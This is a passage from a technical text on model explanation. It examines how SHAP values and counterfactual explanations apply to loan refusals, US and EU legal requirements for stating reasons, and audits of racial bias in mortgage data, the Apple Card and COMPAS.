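Except in special cases, someone also has to supply the causal diagram, and the method assumes that the diagram leaves out no hidden confounders. That assumption is false in the renewal simulation, where product need is a hidden confounder. Setting any of the other seven recorded features would not stop product need from influencing both discounts and renewals, so the corrected value for a large discount would still be negative. Ad spend would also still get credit, because it predicts renewal well in the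 contexts that leave out usage and the last upgrade.

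## Explaining a refused loan

A company that misreads a SHAP chart of its renewals can waste money on advertising. When a lender refuses a loan, the person reading the explanation is often the applicant, who can't inspect the model or the data and may spend years acting on the lender's letter.

An applicant who asks why the lender refused her may want to know what moved her score, what change would reverse the decision, or what would make her likelier to repay. SHAP addresses only the first question. The second depends on the lender's cut-off, which the SHAP formula does not include, and the third is about her finances rather than the lender's model.

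Suppose a model predicts a 15% risk of default for the average applicant. It adds 0.6 percentage points for each year an applicant's credit history is shorter than average, 1 point for each $1,000 borrowed above the average, and 0.1 points for each $1,000 of income below the average. It subtracts points at the same rates for longer histories, smaller loans and higher incomes. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 21%.

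| Feature | Applicant | Average | SHAP value | Her predicted risk with this feature at the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 5 years | 15 years | +6 | 22% |
| Loan amount | $17,000 | $12,000 | +5 | 23% |
| Income | $40,000 | $60,000 | +2 | 26% |

The applicant's predicted risk is 28%, and her short credit history has the largest SHAP value. An average history would lower her risk only to 22%, which is still too high for approval, and would normally take her ten years to build. Borrowing $10,000 instead of $17,000 would lower it to 21%, and the lender would approve the loan. She can't work out from the SHAP values how much less to borrow, because they would be the same if the lender refused only applicants above 25%, in which case a $14,000 loan would have been small enough.

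She would probably be likelier to repay a smaller loan, since the instalments would be smaller. But the model's one point per thousand dollars may not measure that effect, because it comes from comparing people who asked for different amounts. Those people may differ in other ways, as the customers who got large discounts did in the renewal simulation. To measure the effect, a lender would have to vary the amounts at random among similar applicants. The difference between predicted risk and the actual chance of repayment is clearer with credit history. In the United States, a person can lengthen a short record by becoming an authorised user of a relative's old credit card, which could lower her predicted risk without making her any likelier to repay.

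### Resetting features in LendingClub's records

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, asked which version of SHAP, marginal or conditional, would be more useful to refused applicants. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, using records of loans issued through LendingClub, an American peer-to-peer lending site. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value under each version. They then reset the features to their means one after another in the order of each ranking, up to ten features, and recorded the predicted log-odds of default after each step.

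The predicted log-odds fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This follows almost directly from the arithmetic, because a logistic regression computes the log-odds as a weighted sum:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \sum_i \beta_i x_i$$

Resetting feature i to its mean μᵢ lowers the log-odds by βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is the feature's marginal SHAP value. Resetting features in descending order of marginal value therefore lowers the log-odds as fast as possible. The conditional version also gives credit to features that merely correlate with the ones the model uses, and resetting those features changes the log-odds little or not at all. The experiment illustrates well what the marginal version measures, but it is weak evidence that the marginal version is better in general.

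The fall is in the model's prediction, not in anyone's real risk of default. The same procedure would lower the predicted log-odds for borrowers who defaulted years ago, and they would still have defaulted. The resets also only change values in a file, and an applicant often can't make the same changes in life. For example, Chen and colleagues mention age among the features, and an applicant can't change their age to the mean.

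### The dispute over value functions

The experiment was part of a dispute about which value function is right. Janzing and colleagues assume that a SHAP value should measure how a program's output depends on its inputs, and that the inputs cause the output. They conclude that the marginal formula is the correct definition, not just an approximation, and ask other researchers to stop trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional formula.

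*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) has been criticized for using the conditional formula, which averages the model's predictions given the values of the known features. The paper argues that the payoff for a group of features should be the best guess at the prediction by someone who knows only those features. If the best guess is the one with the smallest average squared error, the conditional formula gives it. The paper also argues that features in real data are very rarely independent, so filling in the unknown features without regard to the known ones can give a badly wrong answer, even for a linear model.

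Another objection is that the marginal version runs the model on impossible applicants, such as someone with a tiny income and an enormous mortgage. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, a paper on software for computing conditional values, argue that the model's output for such combinations has little practical relevance because they were absent from the training data. They credit their group's earlier work with first identifying the problem.

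Each side also ran experiments, but these can't settle the matter because each experiment assumes the definition it appears to support. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took the right answer for a feature to be its weight times its distance from the average. That is the marginal formula, and the marginal version came closer to it. Aas and colleagues took the conditional values to be the true ones and found that ordinary Kernel SHAP was far from them. In one simulation with ten features, its average error was 1.18, compared with 0.20 for their best method.

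The choice between conditional and marginal SHAP values can change what a lender tells a customer. Aas and colleagues explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features summarising a year of bank balances and transactions. They sorted the features into twelve groups and added up the SHAP values in each. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk the most under the conditional version and lowered it the most under the marginal version. Nobody knows the true values in this case, but Aas and colleagues prefer the conditional result because of their simulations.

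A small example shows how the signs can differ. A risk score adds 3 points for each standard deviation of card debt above the average and subtracts 1 point for each standard deviation of card spending above the average. Both features are normally distributed, and their correlation is 0.8. An applicant who is one standard deviation above the average on both has a score 2 points above the average.

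| Version | Card debt | Card spending |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | +3 | −1 |
| Conditional | +1.4 | +0.6 |

Someone who knows only that her spending is high will expect her debt to be 0.8 units above average and her score to be 3 × 0.8 − 1, or 1.4 points, above average. If her debt is already known, learning about her spending lowers the expected score by 0.2. The average of these two changes, +0.6, is the conditional SHAP value for her spending. A lender that used this value would give heavy card spending as a reason for refusing her, even though her score would have been worse if she had spent less and owed the same.

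Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between the two versions depends on the purpose. A refused applicant wants to know about the bank's model, so the values should be "true to the model", which calls for the marginal version. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares little about one particular model, so the values should be "true to the data", which calls for the conditional version because it spreads credit across correlated genes. Chen and colleagues tested this by simulating a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, using real gene measurements from leukaemia patients. They ranked the genes by their SHAP values in a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, and the conditional version recovered more of the 40 than the marginal version.

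They could also get the same benefit by training a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes and then using marginal values. This took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop. The simulated response was the sum of the 40 genes plus random noise, so no hidden factor affected both the genes and the response. Real patients may well have such factors, and values that are true to the data would then reflect them too.

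Chen and colleagues settle most of the dispute, because the two sides' first premises are answers to different questions. The objection about impossible applicants survives, however, since it applies even when the aim is to explain the model. Two of Janzing's co-authors later accepted it. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, find fault with both versions. They propose to set the known features, as in the marginal version, but to average only over a region Z of realistic inputs:

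$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid \mathrm{do}(X_S = x_S),\ X \in Z\bigr]$$

The compromise can have the same fault as the conditional version, which gives credit to features the model doesn't use. In the example with two features that are always equal, where the model uses only x₁, the realistic inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Setting x₂ to 1 leaves only (1, 1), so the payoff rises to 1 and x₂ again gets 1/4. For a refusal letter, the marginal version still seems the best choice, because a lender shouldn't cite a feature that its model didn't use. But the lender ought to check how much of the result comes from combinations of feature values that no real applicant has.

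### When the top feature doesn't affect the decision

Even a perfect account of the score can mislead about the decision, because the lender approves or refuses by comparing the score with a cut-off. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, show this with a score built from three yes-or-no features. To put it in loan terms, let M be a missed payment, B an unpaid bill and H a recent house move, each 1 if present and 0 if not. The score is

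$$M + B + 10MH + 10BH$$

and the lender refuses anybody who scores 1 or more. An applicant with all three scores 22. Measured from an applicant with none of them, the SHAP values are 6 for the missed payment, 6 for the unpaid bill and 10 for the house move. But the house move never affects a decision. It raises the score only of people who have a missed payment or an unpaid bill, and the lender refuses them anyway.

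An obvious remedy is to explain the decision instead of the score, by making the payoff 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. The house move then correctly gets zero. Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that this isn't enough, because three different lenders can produce identical values for the same applicant:

| The lender refuses people with | SHAP values for M, B and H | What would reverse the refusal |
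|---|---|---|
| a missed payment or an unpaid bill | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | removing both |
| a missed payment and an unpaid bill | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | removing either one |
| all three features, or exactly one of M and B without H | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | removing any one of the three |

Under the third rule, which no sensible lender would use, the house move is decisive but still gets a SHAP value of zero. Its effects cancel when averaged over the orders in which features can be added, as they did for honours in the college example.

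The last column of the table contains counterfactual explanations. Fernández-Loría and colleagues define one as a set of features for which resetting all of them to chosen reference values changes the decision, but resetting only some does not. One decision can have several such explanations. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) separates necessary reasons from sufficient ones, and classifies nearly all existing counterfactual methods as producing sufficient reasons for single cases. In the opening example, borrowing $10,000 was sufficient for approval but not necessary, since a somewhat smaller loan combined with a higher income would also have been approved.

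Fernández-Loría and colleagues found the same problems in real loan records. They took 71,938 three-year LendingClub loans with a 13% interest rate, trained a logistic regression on twelve features, and simulated a lender that refuses applicants with a predicted risk above 23%. They explained four refusals, this time with SHAP values for the decision, and the loan amount had the largest value in all four.

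The first applicant, who wanted $28,000, had six counterfactual explanations. In one, resetting the loan amount to the average was enough by itself to reverse the refusal. Each of the other five combined a low income with something else, such as a short credit history. The fourth applicant had the same most important features but fifteen counterfactual explanations, and shared only the one about the loan amount with the first applicant.

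They then supposed that the fourth applicant could change only the loan amount and the income. Each had a SHAP value of 0.5, and changing either one would have reversed the refusal. When they lowered the lender's cut-off by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed to change both to reverse it, but the SHAP values stayed at 0.5 each.

Counterfactual explanations also depend heavily on the reference values. The first applicant's loan was $16,122 above the average loan, but only $123 above a model's prediction for an otherwise similar applicant whom the lender approves. The applicant's income was $9,065 below the overall average, but $32,568 below the predicted income. Using the predicted values as the reference changed the explanation for the refusal from the loan amount to the income. Fernández-Loría and colleagues recommend choosing the reference to suit the reader. An investor deciding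 whether to fund a loan may want a comparison with all borrowers. That comparison may be less useful to a 20-year-old student, who probably has a short credit history because she is young.

### Reasons and advice

A counterfactual explanation answers the applicant's second question, about reversing the decision, but not the third. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an influential proposal for using such explanations, says that they describe the system's beliefs, which "need not reflect reality". Fernández-Loría and colleagues likewise distinguish the causes of a system's decision from causes in the world.

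Even an accurate counterfactual explanation can be bad advice, because changing one feature can change another. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, use the example of a lender that looks at income and time in the current job. Suppose it gives 1 point for every thousand dollars of income and 3 points for every year in the job, and requires 60 points. An applicant who earns $40,000 and has been in her job four years has 52 points. The lender tells her that an income $8,000 higher would have been enough. She finds a new job that pays $50,000, which resets her time in the job to zero, and her score drops to 50. Staying two more years and getting a raise of only $2,000 would have given her 60 points.

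She went wrong partly because the lender told her what to change and not what to leave alone. Barocas and colleagues describe several other ways for such advice to fail:

- The lender may retrain its model before the applicant has made the change.
- The model may favour people with two to four years in a job over people with five, so that someone who overshoots the target does worse.
- The change may qualify her only for a loan at a high interest rate, when she wanted a cheap one.

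The most useful advice for a refused applicant depends on facts that the lender doesn't have, such as whether she is about to have a baby. The lender could collect those facts, but only by intruding further into her life.

Barocas and colleagues distinguish this kind of advice from a statement of the reasons for a refusal. Advice should highlight the features that are easiest to change, while a statement of reasons should highlight whatever counted most against the applicant, including things she can't change, because she may want to contest the decision. If the lender gave her only advice, she might never learn that the refusal depended on a characteristic such as race. In the opening example, the main reason is her credit history and the best advice is to borrow less, so she needs a letter that includes both.

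### What US law asks for

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American anti-discrimination law, and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. As Barocas and colleagues explain, lenders usually give no more than four. They must disclose the actual reasons and may not leave out a principal one. But they don't have to say how a factor counted against the applicant, so they can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence." They also don't have to say what would change the decision.

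The official interpretation of Regulation B, first published in 1985, suggests two ways to pick the principal reasons for a refusal. Both compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average, taken either over all applicants or over those whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum for approval. If a model simply adds up a score for each factor, the difference between the applicant's score and the average is the marginal SHAP value, apart from its sign if the model scores risk. The regulators had therefore described a special case of SHAP 32 years before Lundberg and Lee's paper.

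The choice of comparison group can change the main reason given in the letter. In the opening example, suppose the applicants the lender only just approves have on average 8 years of credit history, a loan of $12,000 and an income of $43,000, which gives a predicted risk of 20.9%. The refused applicant's SHAP values relative to this group are +5 for the loan amount, +1.8 for her credit history and +0.3 for her income. The main reason is now the loan amount, whereas it was her credit history when she was compared with everybody.

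A list of the features with the largest adverse SHAP values can therefore meet Regulation B, if the lender uses the marginal version, computes it accurately and describes the features specifically. The conditional version is risky because it may list a feature that the model didn't use, which can't be an actual reason. The list still has the weakness that Fernández-Loría and colleagues found, since a feature can raise a score a lot without affecting the decision. The two methods in the official interpretation share this weakness, because neither is based on what would have changed the outcome.

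The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, published guidance on this and later withdrew it. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. A footnote added that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate the model, and that a lender must be able to validate the approximation. This is directly relevant to Kernel SHAP, which estimates its values from samples. Under *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), lenders could not simply pick reasons from the sample form attached to Regulation B, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", if those did not specifically and accurately describe the principal reasons for the refusal.

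The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. They were among 67 documents withdrawn that day, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's notice for small businesses, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final. The circulars explained how the CFPB read the law, and withdrawing them did not change Regulation B. A lender that uses a complex model still has to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing a loan, but it no longer has the agency's explanation of what that means for algorithms.

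### What EU law asks for

European law comes closer to requiring an explanation of how the decision works. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a person subject to certain automated decisions can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy enough.

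The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to produce the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or algorithm is not enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against hers.

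A bare SHAP list probably falls short of this. It shows which of the applicant's data affected the score and by how much, but not how a different value would have changed the result, and most customers would struggle to understand a chart in log-odds. A lender would do better to describe in words which data it used and how, and to report how the result changed when it ran a few different values through the model. For the applicant in the opening example, it could say that it would have approved a loan of $10,000. The judgment concerns the information she gets about the decision, so even a complete answer wouldn't tell her what would make her more likely to repay.

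Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them and rely on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness but not those used to detect fraud. The bank or other organisation using the system must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so it matters most for decisions outside the data protection rules, for example because a loan officer made the final choice.

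Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems of this type to 2 December 2027. The Article 86 right depends on the system being high-risk, so an applicant refused before that date can't count on it.

A SHAP list would cover part of what Article 86 requires. It could help identify the main elements of a decision when the score determined that decision. It can't show what role the score played, because that depends on where the lender set the cut-off, whether a loan officer could overrule the model, and whether anyone did.

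## Looking for racial discrimination in mortgage and recidivism models

Discrimination usually becomes visible only when someone compares many decisions. An auditor who suspects a lender or a court of treating people differently by race may start by finding race on a SHAP chart, but the size of its SHAP value doesn't by itself show whether the model discriminates. The value can be small in a model that discriminates and large in one that doesn't.

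The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes the two kinds of discrimination that lending law generally recognised. Disparate treatment is the deliberate use of a characteristic such as race or sex in a lending decision. Disparate impact occurs when a policy that looks neutral leads to unequal outcomes for a protected group. A SHAP value for race can be evidence of disparate treatment because it can show that the model uses race. It is poor evidence about disparate impact, which can occur even when a model never receives anyone's race.

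### Race in New York's mortgage records

Most US mortgage lenders have to report their applications, including each applicant's race, to the government. *Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) used these records to compare a SHAP value for race with an estimate of race's causal effect on lenders' decisions. The data covered 89,465 applications for home-purchase mortgages in New York State in 2022. Lenders denied 17.0% of the 6,744 Black applicants and 9.5% of the 82,721 white ones. On average, the Black applicants had lower incomes, owed more relative to their incomes, and wanted to borrow a larger share of the home's price.

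The study treats these financial variables as mediators, because past and present discrimination affects people's finances and finances affect lenders' decisions. It therefore splits the effect of race into two parts:

$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y(1, M_0) - Y(0, M_0)\bigr] \qquad \text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y(1, M_1) - Y(1, M_0)\bigr]$$

Y(a, m) is 1 if a lender would deny an applicant of race a (1 for Black, 0 for white) with finances m, and 0 otherwise. M₀ and M₁ are random draws from the finances of white and Black applicants, respectively, in similar neighbourhoods. The direct effect compares Black and white applicants with the same finances. The indirect effect keeps race fixed and changes the finances.

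| Quantity | Percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of race on denial | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Indirect effect through finances | 6.1 | 4.1 to 8.0 |
| SHAP credit for race | 0.8 | none given |

Rajamanickam attributes 2.4 points of the indirect effect to the debt-to-income ratio, 1.6 to credit scores, 1.4 to income and 0.7 to the size of the loan relative to the home's value.

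A made-up model shows how SHAP can attribute a racial gap to variables correlated with race. The model raises an applicant's predicted risk of denial by 2 points for each point of debt-to-income ratio, and by 2 more if the applicant is Black. Black applicants' ratios are 3 points higher on average, so their average predicted risk is 8 points higher than white applicants'. Under the marginal version of SHAP, the groups' average values differ by 2 points for race and 6 for debt, so an auditor who looked only at race would miss most of the gap. If the lender deletes the race term, everybody's SHAP value for race becomes zero, but Black applicants' predicted risk is still 6 points higher on average.

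Debt and credit scores absorb the indirect effect of race, which explains why race's SHAP value of 0.8 is far below the total gap of 7.9 points. Rajamanickam gives this absorption as the reason the value is also lower than the direct effect of 1.9, but it can't be, because SHAP recovers the direct effect exactly in the made-up model.

### Comparing 0.8 with 1.9

The two numbers may not even differ, since the confidence interval for the direct effect runs from 0.1 to 3.6 and so includes 0.8. They may also be different kinds of quantity. SHAP produces one value for race per applicant, and Rajamanickam doesn't state how the study combined 89,465 of them into one number. Suppose that race adds exactly 1.9 points to the predicted risk of every Black applicant. About 7.5% of the applicants are Black, so the usual ways of summarising the SHAP values give these results:

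| Summary of the SHAP values for race | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average for Black applicants minus average for white applicants | 1.9 |
| Average for Black applicants | 1.8 |
| Average absolute value over all applicants | 0.26 |

SHAP's bar charts show the last summary by default. If 0.8 is a summary of this kind, SHAP would have overstated the direct effect, because 0.8 would correspond to about 5.7 points, three times the causal estimate.

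By the same arithmetic, a chart that ranks features by average absolute SHAP value can understate the effect of race. If a lender added 10 points to the risk of every Black applicant in a population like this one, the average absolute value for race would be only 1.4, because 92% of the applicants are white and have values close to zero. Race could then rank below a dozen harmless features. Averaging the SHAP values separately for each group avoids this.

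Both numbers also describe a classifier that Rajamanickam trained on the decisions of many lenders, not a lender's own model. Some of those lenders may have treated race very differently from others.

### Whether the direct effect is a sound yardstick

The records contain no credit scores. Rajamanickam inferred them from interest rates for applicants who got a loan, and from the lender's stated reason for denial for those who didn't. An applicant denied for bad credit may therefore get a low score because of the denial. The outcome has leaked into an input, as it did in the cardiovascular screening models. Rajamanickam treats this as ordinary measurement error that probably shrinks the indirect effect, but ordinary error doesn't depend on the outcome. The leak affects both the causal estimate and the classifier that SHAP explained.

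Missing variables are a more basic problem. The study's causal diagram includes inherited wealth and other unrecorded variables that affect both an applicant's finances and the lender's decision. Rajamanickam argues that the method tolerates them, but the proof depends on this step:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y(a,m) \mid A=a, W=w\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid A=a, M=m, W=w\bigr]$$

The left side is the denial rate if everyone of race a in neighbourhoods of type w had finances m. The right side is the denial rate among the people in that group who actually had those finances. The two are equal only if these people don't differ from the rest of the group in any unrecorded way that matters to lenders, but in the diagram they do.

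The resulting error can go in either direction. Suppose that lenders ignore race, and that savings reduce both an applicant's debts and the chance of a denial. Black applicants have more debt on average, so a Black applicant whose debts are as low as a white applicant's probably has some other advantage, such as larger savings. Comparing the two at equal debt would make lenders seem to prefer Black applicants, and where lenders do discriminate, the same error could hide it. Debt is a collider here, like the glucose reading in the diabetes simulation. If Black applicants instead have less wealth than white applicants with the same debts, the comparison would suggest discrimination even if lenders were responding only to wealth.

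The study reports that a missing variable would need to be associated with both race and denial by a risk ratio of at least 1.68 to explain away the direct effect. Rajamanickam regards only values well above 2 as reassuring. The same formula gives a ratio of only about 1.1 for the lower end of the confidence interval.

Rajamanickam also calls 1.9 points a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination. The bound is meant to apply to a slightly different effect, in which each applicant keeps the finances they personally would have had if white. Each version of the direct effect is a difference between two averages. Rajamanickam argues that the first average is larger in the personal version, but the same argument applies to the second, so the difference could be larger or smaller. The study gives good evidence that lenders denied Black applicants more often and that recorded finances are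 associated with much of the gap, but much weaker evidence of direct discrimination.

### A feature the model never saw

Other features can still carry information about race after it is removed from a model. Whether SHAP can reveal such a proxy depends on the value function, and researchers also disagree about which value function to use for refusal letters.

Chen and colleagues tested this with body mass index (BMI). They trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 Americans to predict death within five years. The inputs were age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not BMI. The marginal version gives BMI zero credit for everybody. The conditional version gives BMI some credit, and the other features relatively less, because BMI and waist size are correlated. They suggest that the conditional version could detect a model's hidden reliance on a sensitive feature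 that its developers had left out.

In the made-up mortgage model, the differences between Black and white applicants' average SHAP values for race would be as follows, assuming that the debt ratio alone barely reveals an applicant's race:

| Model | Gap in predicted risk | Race, marginal | Race, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses debt and race | 8 | 2 | about 5 |
| uses debt only | 6 | 0 | 3 |

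In the second row, learning an applicant's race first changes the expected prediction by the full 6-point gap, and learning it after the debt ratio changes nothing. The conditional SHAP value for race is the average of these changes, 3 points. A large conditional value for race therefore shows that something in the model is acting as a proxy for race, but not that the model uses race itself, so the second inference fails.

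However, the size of race's value is hard to interpret because duplicate columns change conditional values, as the language column did for the lender that favoured one group. A second debt column would lower race's value from 3 to 2. Subtracting the average prediction for white applicants from the average for Black applicants gives the gap of 6 directly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler tools, such as checking correlations, can also find proxies.

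Even the conditional version of SHAP can miss a difference in how a model's scores affect two groups. In an example from *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023), a feature takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and the protected characteristic is its square. One group therefore has values of −2 and 2, and the other has −1 and 1. If the model's score is the feature itself, both groups average zero, so group membership gets a SHAP value of exactly zero for everybody in both versions. Yet a lender that refused anyone who scored above 1.5 would refuse half of the first group and nobody in the second.

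### Comparing the groups' SHAP values

Mougan and colleagues propose looking at the SHAP values of all the other features. They train a second classifier, called an inspector, to guess a person's group from those values. If the inspector does no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.5, they conclude that the model treats the groups equally. Mougan Navarro restated the test in 2025 alongside a similar method for detecting explanation shift, and Ferrara's *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) includes it in a broader set of audit tools.

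The test is stricter than comparing predictions. SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the base value, so if they have the same distribution in both groups, the predictions do too. But predictions can match when SHAP values differ. For example, a model might add an average of 2 points to one group's scores because of income and subtract 2 because of debt, and do the opposite for the other group. The average scores would match, but the inspector could tell the groups apart by their SHAP values.

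Like the monitoring of explanation shift, the test ignores differences that don't affect the model. In one simulation, a feature correlated with the protected characteristic, but the outcome didn't depend on it. The inspector's AUC stayed near 0.5, while a classifier that used the raw features gave a false positive.

Mougan and colleagues then trained a model to predict income from US census data. The inspector distinguished racial groups better from the model's SHAP values than from its predictions alone. Education was a strong proxy for race, while hours worked mattered less.

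A pass is weaker evidence than it seems, because an AUC of 0.5 shows only that this particular inspector detected no difference. Mougan and colleagues used logistic regression, which can't detect a difference in spread and would score exactly 0.5 on their own example of the squared feature.

A failure is even harder to interpret. In a linear model, the marginal SHAP value for debt is the debt ratio, shifted and rescaled. If Black applicants have more debt on average, their SHAP values for debt will differ too, and the inspector will detect the difference. Almost any credit model would fail, including one that applies a single published formula to everybody. A successful inspector proves only that the groups' SHAP values differ, though Ferrara takes it as proof that the model treats the groups differently. Whether the model should use the features responsible is a separate question, since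 some of them, such as education in a model of income, do help to predict the outcome.

### The Apple Card

In November 2019 an entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's founders reported something similar. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, raised both women's limits within days, and the New York State Department of Financial Services opened an investigation.

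The regulator ran a regression on nearly 400,000 applications from New Yorkers and found no evidence of disparate treatment or disparate impact. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. For every person who complained to the regulator, the bank could name the factors behind the decision, such as credit score, debt, income or missed payments. The couples shared their money but typically had different credit records, for example because only one spouse's name was on the mortgage.

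Cickovic and Serafino, in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on a blog by Bank of England staff, cite the case as one that attribution methods struggle to explain, because women seemed to get lower credit limits than men with similar profiles. The regulator's findings contradict that description. An accurate list of factors would have answered the individual complaints quite well, but it would not have shown why one spouse's credit record was thinner or whether the bank's decisions were fair to women in general. The regulator answered the last question by comparing outcomes, although its report omits the regression's coefficients and full list of controls. The regulator also warns that income and credit history can carry past discrimination into present decisions even when a lender obeys the law.

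Cickovic and Serafino's own experiment gives another reason not to rely on where race or sex falls in a ranking. They generated data with 50 features and a known formula for the outcome, trained four kinds of model, and checked whether SHAP and three other methods ranked the features correctly. When the features were independent, the rankings were nearly perfect. When typical correlations between features were only about 0.2, agreement with the true ranking usually fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 means identical order. Because the true ranking comes from the formula for the outcome, some of the disagreement may come from errors in the models rather than in the explanations.

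### COMPAS and the stand-in model

American courts use COMPAS, a commercial risk score with a secret formula, to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In May 2016, Angwin, Larson and colleagues reported in *Machine Bias*, a ProPublica investigation, that the software was "biased against blacks." Part of their evidence was a model they had fitted to the scores.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* fits a logistic regression to 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict whether COMPAS gave each one a medium or high score instead of a low one. The predictors are race, sex, age, earlier offences, the seriousness of the charge, and whether the defendant was arrested again within two years. Being Black raised the log-odds of a higher score by 0.477, which ProPublica reported as a 45% higher chance of getting one. That figure applies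 to a man aged 25 to 45 with no earlier offences, who faces a felony charge and was not arrested again. Being Black raises his chance in the model from 18% to 26%. If he has five earlier offences, it raises his chance from 45% to 57%, a relative increase of only about a quarter.

ProPublica did not use SHAP, but SHAP users often make the same kind of inference. An auditor without access to a model trains a second model on its outputs, explains the second model, and attributes the explanation to the original. A SHAP analysis of ProPublica's regression would give each Black defendant a value of about +0.23 for race, which is the race coefficient (0.477) multiplied by 1 minus the share of Black defendants (0.51). That value would be correct for the regression, but COMPAS might work differently.

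Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) argue in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that an accurate stand-in for COMPAS can rely on race even if COMPAS does not, because race is correlated with age and criminal history in the recidivism data. This is an instance of the Rashomon effect, in which many models predict about equally well while relying on different features. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) makes the general point that a stand-in can match a secret model almost perfectly and still use completely different features.

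Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct part of COMPAS. They plotted raw scores against age and traced the lowest score at each age, assuming that people with those scores had no other risk factors. This lower edge was curved, although the company's documentation describes a straight line. It fell by 0.056 points a year up to the age of 33 and more slowly after that. They subtracted the curve from everyone's score and tried to predict the remainder with and without race. Including race reduced the typical error from 0.572 to 0.562 in a linear model, and three more flexible methods gave similarly small improvements. They concluded that COMPAS probably depends on race only weakly, if at all, once age and criminal history are known.

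They also accuse ProPublica of assuming that the score depends linearly on age, but ProPublica's published regression uses three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. The criticism still has merit because the median Black defendant was 27 and the median white defendant 33, and both fall in the middle band. According to the reconstructed curve, a 27-year-old scores 0.34 points higher than a 33-year-old because of age alone, and the regression could have attributed some of that difference to race.

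The reconstruction doesn't rule out that COMPAS depends on race either. Adding about 0.2 points to every Black defendant's score would be enough to produce the small improvement from 0.572 to 0.562, and being four years younger adds as much to the score of someone under 33. The difference could also come from the answers about work, education and drug use, which Rudin and colleagues didn't have. They describe the weak dependence on race as a hypothesis and argue that courts should use transparent models, whose dependence on race anyone could check.

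The researchers describe COMPAS as based on 137 questionnaire items, but they may also have overestimated how much was missing. The software's owner, equivant, states in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to another paper, that most of those items record a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score.

*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) attributes the whole COMPAS scandal to ProPublica's flawed explanation of the scores. But ProPublica also compared the scores with what the defendants later did, and those results don't depend on a model that approximates COMPAS.

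### Testing the outcomes

ProPublica counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the defendant would be arrested again. These are the results for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants over two years:

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| Higher score, among those not arrested again (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among those arrested again (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
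| Arrested again, among those with a higher score (precision) | 63% | 59% |

The first error rate looks like plain evidence of bias, but its size depends on how often each group is arrested again. If p is that share, the four quantities are tied together by arithmetic:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \cdot (1 - \text{false negative rate})$$

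If COMPAS had been as precise for white defendants as for Black ones, and had missed the same share of those who were arrested again, its false positive rate for white defendants would have been 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. When groups' rearrest rates differ, an imperfect score can't have the same precision, false negative rate and false positive rate for each group, so an auditor has to decide which errors matter most and defend the choice.

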